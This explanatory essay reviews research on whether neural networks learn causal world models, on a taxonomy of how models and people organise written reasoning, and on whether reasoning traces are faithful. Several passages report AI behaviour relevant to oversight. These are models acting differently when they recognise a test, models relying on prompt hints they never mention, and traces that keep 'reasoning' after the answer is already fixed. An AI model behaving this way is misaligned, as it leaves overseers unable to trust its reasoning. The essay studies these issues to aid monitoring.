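Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each its own token. Neighbouring bins therefore began training with unrelated vectors, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. A probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate for calculating distances reliably.

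Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input. Newton's law needs only two, because the current and previous positions together give the planet's velocity. With two positions as input, a linear probe could read the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for force was about 0.9, but a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998.

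The same type of network learned something like Newton's or Kepler's account, depending on how much of the past it was given. The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction may therefore favour a network that represents less about causes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newton-like network would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also relied on probes and did not intervene on the force.

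### Must a robust agent know what causes what?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The fewer mistakes the agent makes, the more accurate the model, and for a perfect agent it is exact. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To make good decisions straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

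The proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's choices. In a toy version, an agent bets each evening on whether the lights will be on or off. An experimenter announces that they will blow the fuse with probability *q*, and otherwise force the lights to stay on. If the lights go out with probability *p* when the fuse blows, they go out with probability *q* × *p* overall. The best bet changes from "on" to "off" when *q* × *p* reaches 0.5. If the agent changes its bet at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

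An agent that makes small mistakes might change its bet anywhere between 0.6 and 0.65, which would only narrow *p* to between 0.77 and 0.83. By repeating this with many combinations of changes, the experimenter can recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's reward. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to know what influences that outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

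The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, alone and in combination, although it is told which change has occurred. Its decisions must not affect the environment, as when a system makes a prediction that nobody acts on. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced cases a cause makes no difference to the best decision.

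No real system fully meets the first requirement, and Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned only part of the causal model. Nobody showed that the orbit network could handle such a range of changes, so it is not a counterexample.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the causal model takes. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's decisions are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew all the decisions could work out the model. A vast table listing the best decision after every possible change would qualify, although it looks nothing like a graph. So the theorem gives researchers no reason to expect a probe to find causes and effects arranged as a graph in a network's activations.

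Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later relaxed one of the assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extending the proof to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot moving through a factory. Richens, Everitt and two colleagues pursued a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work for decisions under uncertainty.

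The extraction method may be the most useful part for safety researchers, since it requires only the agent's decisions, not its activations. Richens and Everitt tried it on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered the causal structure more accurately when the agent made fewer mistakes. A real agent deals with far more variables, and few experimenters could change all of them. They would also infer the wrong causal model if the agent recognised the experiment as a test and behaved differently.

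## How people and models organise their written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can read that reasoning as well as test the models' decisions. The written reasoning, or trace, might rank options, explain one event by another or follow events in order. The four kinds of organisation come from a taxonomy by Kargupta and colleagues, who measured how often each kind appears in the traces of models and people. Traces are behaviour, so they can show how a model presents its reasoning without showing how its activations are arranged.

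### Labelling 192,000 traces

Kargupta and colleagues published their study in November 2025 and revised it a year later, changing many of the figures. The revised version covers 192,212 traces. Of these, 169,552 are text from 16 models with public weights, which worked through 10,597 problems. Another 4,660 come from a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The remaining 18,000 concern images. The study counts them as an eighteenth model, although they are curated examples from an existing dataset.

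GPT-4.1 read every trace and looked for each of the taxonomy's 28 elements. It marked the passages that showed an element and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. "The roast takes longest, so it goes in first", for example, might count towards both ordinal and temporal organisation. Longer traces have room for more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by

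log(368) / log(number of words),

where 368 is the median length. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a typical model trace of 475 words and 2.04 in a typical human one of 326.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the labels. The researchers refined its instructions using two people's scores for a pilot set of traces from 18 volunteers. But the categories are hard to apply consistently. When two people and GPT-4.1 looked for the same elements in research papers, they agreed only moderately.

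Other psychological schemes can serve the same purpose. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a scheme from Alan Schoenfeld's account of how people solve mathematical problems. They sorted thousands of sentences and paragraphs from models' solutions into seven categories, such as planning, carrying out a plan and checking.

### Measuring the link with success

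To find out which elements go with correct answers, Kargupta and colleagues compared how often an element and a correct answer occur together with how often they would by chance. The measure is

log [ share of traces with both / (share with the element × share correct) ],

with negative results set to zero. In an invented set of 100 traces, half are correct. Ten use spatial organisation and 90 use sequential organisation, which means setting out the steps of the reasoning in order.

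| | Correct | Incorrect | Association with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial organisation present | 8 | 2 | ln(0.08 / (0.10 × 0.50)) = 0.47 |
| Spatial organisation absent | 42 | 48 | |
| Sequential organisation present | 48 | 42 | ln(0.48 / (0.90 × 0.50)) = 0.06 |
| Sequential organisation absent | 2 | 8 | |

Traces with spatial organisation are correct more often than those without it, by 33 percentage points (80% against 47%), and the gap is the same for sequential organisation (53% against 20%). Spatial organisation seems to matter far more on this measure, but the measure cannot give a high score to an element that most traces contain whether they succeed or fail. Sequential organisation would have scored only 0.11 even if every correct trace had used it. A normalised version, which the researchers used to study the order of elements, narrows the contrast to 0.19 for spatial organisation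 and 0.09 for sequential.

A rare element's score is also sensitive to changes in a few traces. If two of the eight correct spatial traces had been wrong, the score would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.22. The same change to the sequential traces would have barely affected their score. A high association for a rare kind of organisation is therefore a poor reason to tell models to use it more.

In the real data, the average association over all elements was 0.091 for well-structured problems, such as solving an equation. It was 0.298 for intermediate ones, such as finding a fault, and 0.217 for ill-structured ones, such as moral dilemmas. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that choosing the right elements matters more when a problem has no fixed procedure.

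Differences between models could produce much of this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 92% of the problems that involved analysing a complex case, while the much smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B succeeded on 5%. DeepScaleR also used only 15 of the 28 elements regularly, while most models used at least 25. If the calculation pools the models, as it appears to, almost any element will correlate with success because stronger models use more of the elements. Accuracy also varied more between models on intermediate and ill-structured problems, which would make the correlation stronger there.

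### Rank, cause, time and space on the same problems

To compare models directly with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that needed no expertise. Ten were arithmetic stories, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten described a complex case with no single right answer. The researchers recruited people online to think aloud while solving the problems, and analysed 1,346 transcripts from 236 people. They compared these with 450 traces, one per problem from each of 15 models. The table gives the average scores, adjusted for length.

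| Organisation | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Causal | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Temporal | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Spatial | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sequential | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |

People and models used rank, cause and time in similar proportions. Models scored higher on all three, but they scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements, so this doesn't show that they use these three especially often. The difference was larger for sequential organisation, which means laying out steps in order. The models' overall score for it was 67% higher than the score for people talking.

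Spatial organisation was almost absent from both groups. It was frequent in the traces about images, so it was probably rare here because problems such as working out why a friend is slow to answer messages do not require it. A count of spatial reasoning in a set of traces may therefore reflect the choice of problems more than the model.

People and models also adapted to the problem in similar ways. From the arithmetic stories to the complex cases, causal organisation rose by about 0.3 in both groups, but temporal organisation fell by 0.22 in models and stayed level in people.

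None of the four kinds of organisation was a strong sign of a correct answer. Of the four, temporal organisation differed most between correct and incorrect traces, by about 0.25 for people and 0.19 for models. The differences for forward chaining, which means working step by step from known facts towards the goal, were 0.86 and 0.54. Checking whether a model had reasoned about causes or ranks would therefore do little to help an overseer judge whether its answer was right.

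### The dispute over thinking aloud

The human half of this comparison depends on people's ability to report their own thoughts, which psychologists have long disputed. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know why they behave as they do. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice.

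Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the value of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. While working on a problem, people can say what they are attending to. If asked afterwards why they did something, they may no longer have the information and have to guess. Nisbett and Wilson questioned their shoppers afterwards. Ericsson and Simon also recognised that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, because those steps no longer need attention.

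Kargupta and colleagues used the method that Ericsson and Simon defended, but people can still leave steps unsaid. A cook who pictures which dish fits on which shelf may say only "that'll go at the bottom". The transcript would then contain little spatial organisation even if the cook had relied on a detailed mental picture. Kargupta and colleagues accept that silent steps could partly explain why people scored lower on most elements.

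People scored higher than models on two elements that concern the reasoner rather than the problem, self-awareness and awareness of context. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages but is warm in person. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both gave a mismatch in communication styles as the explanation. The participant added that the delay hurt because they found prompt replies reassuring, while the model wrote about "the friendship" as an outside observer would. The problem addresses the reader as "you", which gives a person a natural reason to consult their own feelings, so the difference may reflect who is answering as much as how they reason.

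### Mistakes that read well

People often sounded confused when their reasoning failed. Their score for logical coherence, meaning freedom from contradiction, averaged 1.81 in correct traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones. Models averaged 1.94 in correct traces and only about 0.18 less in incorrect ones. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default. A reader who treats coherence as a sign of sound thinking, as people reasonably do with one another, would therefore miss many of a model's failures.

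Checking better distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones. Verification, which means testing a particular step, scored 0.79 in models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones. Evaluation, a broader judgement of whether the reasoning is on track, scored 1.06 and 0.46.

Both results are tentative. GPT-4.1 both labelled the traces and judged the answers, so it may have marked rambling transcripts down twice. The averages also imply that only about 90 of the 450 model traces were incorrect. If most of these came from the weakest models, the lack of checking could be a habit of weak models rather than a sign that a particular answer is wrong. Comparing correct and incorrect traces from the same model would help settle this.

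Models also checked their work much less on the complex cases than on the arithmetic stories. Their verification score fell by 0.76 and their evaluation score by 0.72, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 for people. Kargupta and colleagues think models may have learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, an AI agent deciding how to handle a complaint against a colleague would check its reasoning less than one adding up invoices, and its overseer would have no known correct answer to compare its decision with.

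### Turning successful traces into instructions

The researchers then tested whether they could improve models' reasoning by describing what successful traces do. They drew each trace as a graph that recorded which elements followed, contained or overlapped one another. For each type of problem, they started with the opening element most closely associated with success, then repeatedly followed the strongest link to a new element until they had seven elements.

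On the equation-type and diagnosis problems, these successful sequences began with selective attention (picking out the relevant details), whereas typical traces went straight to working towards an answer. Kargupta and colleagues compare this difference with research on physics problem-solving, in which experts first represent a problem in terms of its principles while novices work from its surface features.

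Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into instructions, which the researchers put before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types, half of which the model had originally got right. On average, the instructions made the five strongest models 5.3 percentage points more accurate and the five weakest 3.6 points less accurate. The average gain across all 15 models was 0.9 points. The strongest models gained most on ill-structured problems (9.7 points) and, among those, on dilemmas (18.8 points).

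This experiment changed what the models were told, so it is better evidence of causation than the correlations are. But it compared the instructions only with no instructions, so any careful guide might have helped. The researchers did not test an equally detailed guide with the elements in another order. The prompt for dilemmas was also the longest, at 1,215 words.

The scoring could also explain part of the large gain on dilemmas, without any improvement in the reasoning. When a problem had no verifiable answer, GPT-4.1 compared the model's answer with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. These instructions may have led models to answer more like Claude, which could have raised their scores.

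The result is still of practical interest because the strong models could evidently follow a plan they did not adopt by themselves. But the plan took the names of its elements from psychology and their order from the statistics of models' own traces. All the text models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already begin differently.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A model's written reasoning can be well organised without affecting its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt to the written steps and from there to the answer. A model can also bypass the steps and answer directly from the prompt. The steps may then look plausible, and even agree with the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without them.

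One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. According to the survey in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This resembles the shoppers and their stockings, but AI researchers have the advantage of being able to remove the hint and run the same model again on the same question. Nobody can make a shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice.

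*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. It estimated when each model had internally settled on an answer and compared this with the point at which the answer appeared in its written reasoning. The two points often differed. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out.

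The measurement is better at detecting when a model commits to an answer than which answer it commits to, and it may miss answers that a model encodes in a more complicated way. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Text written after a model commits to an answer can still be useful, since the model might find a mistake and change its answer.

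Other evidence is more favourable to written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, gave substantially more faithful reasoning than comparable models without reasoning training, although the test used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. This fits Russin and colleagues' finding that models could answer ranking questions about familiar items from memory but had to work through the relations for new ones. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust a model's written reasoning on a problem that the model could not solve without it.

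These findings also affect what the labels mean. If a model writes "let me check that" after its answer is fixed, GPT-4.1 may label the sentence as verification even though the check could not have changed the answer. Kargupta and colleagues propose testing each element by altering its outcome and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, if a dinner plan includes the check "five o'clock plus two hours is seven, so the roast will be ready in time", a researcher could change "seven" to "eight" and let the model continue. If the finished plan still had dinner at seven, the check probably didn't affect the answer.

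*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test and report whether the traces represent a model's internal decision process. Psychologists studying problem-solving took a similar precaution. They coded what people said as a series of operations, then compared these operations with an independent record of what the people had done.

### Reading traces and reading activations

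For safety researchers, the labels are most useful for deciding which traces to examine more closely. Applying them doesn't require access to a model's weights, and a program can label far more text than people could read. A monitor could flag a confident recommendation that contains no check, or an explanation of a system failure that considers only one cause. It should not treat fluent, coherent reasoning as a sign that a trace is safe.

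A label for a written explanation cannot show the form of the underlying representation. For example, Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by ordinary addition, but if someone asked it to explain its answer, it could list the months from September to February. GPT-4.1 might correctly label that explanation as temporal organisation, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had found the answer by going through the months in order.

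The taxonomy does well on only one of the four tests, added value, because it gave researchers a shared set of categories and a human comparison they would otherwise have lacked. It shows that kinds of organisation are present in text, but does not show whether they are present in activations. Nobody has yet systematically edited the labelled passages to test whether models use them, and the resemblance to novices in physics was noticed after the fact. Researchers could still use the labels to decide where to look, for instance by examining the activations at passages that GPT-4.1 labelled causal.
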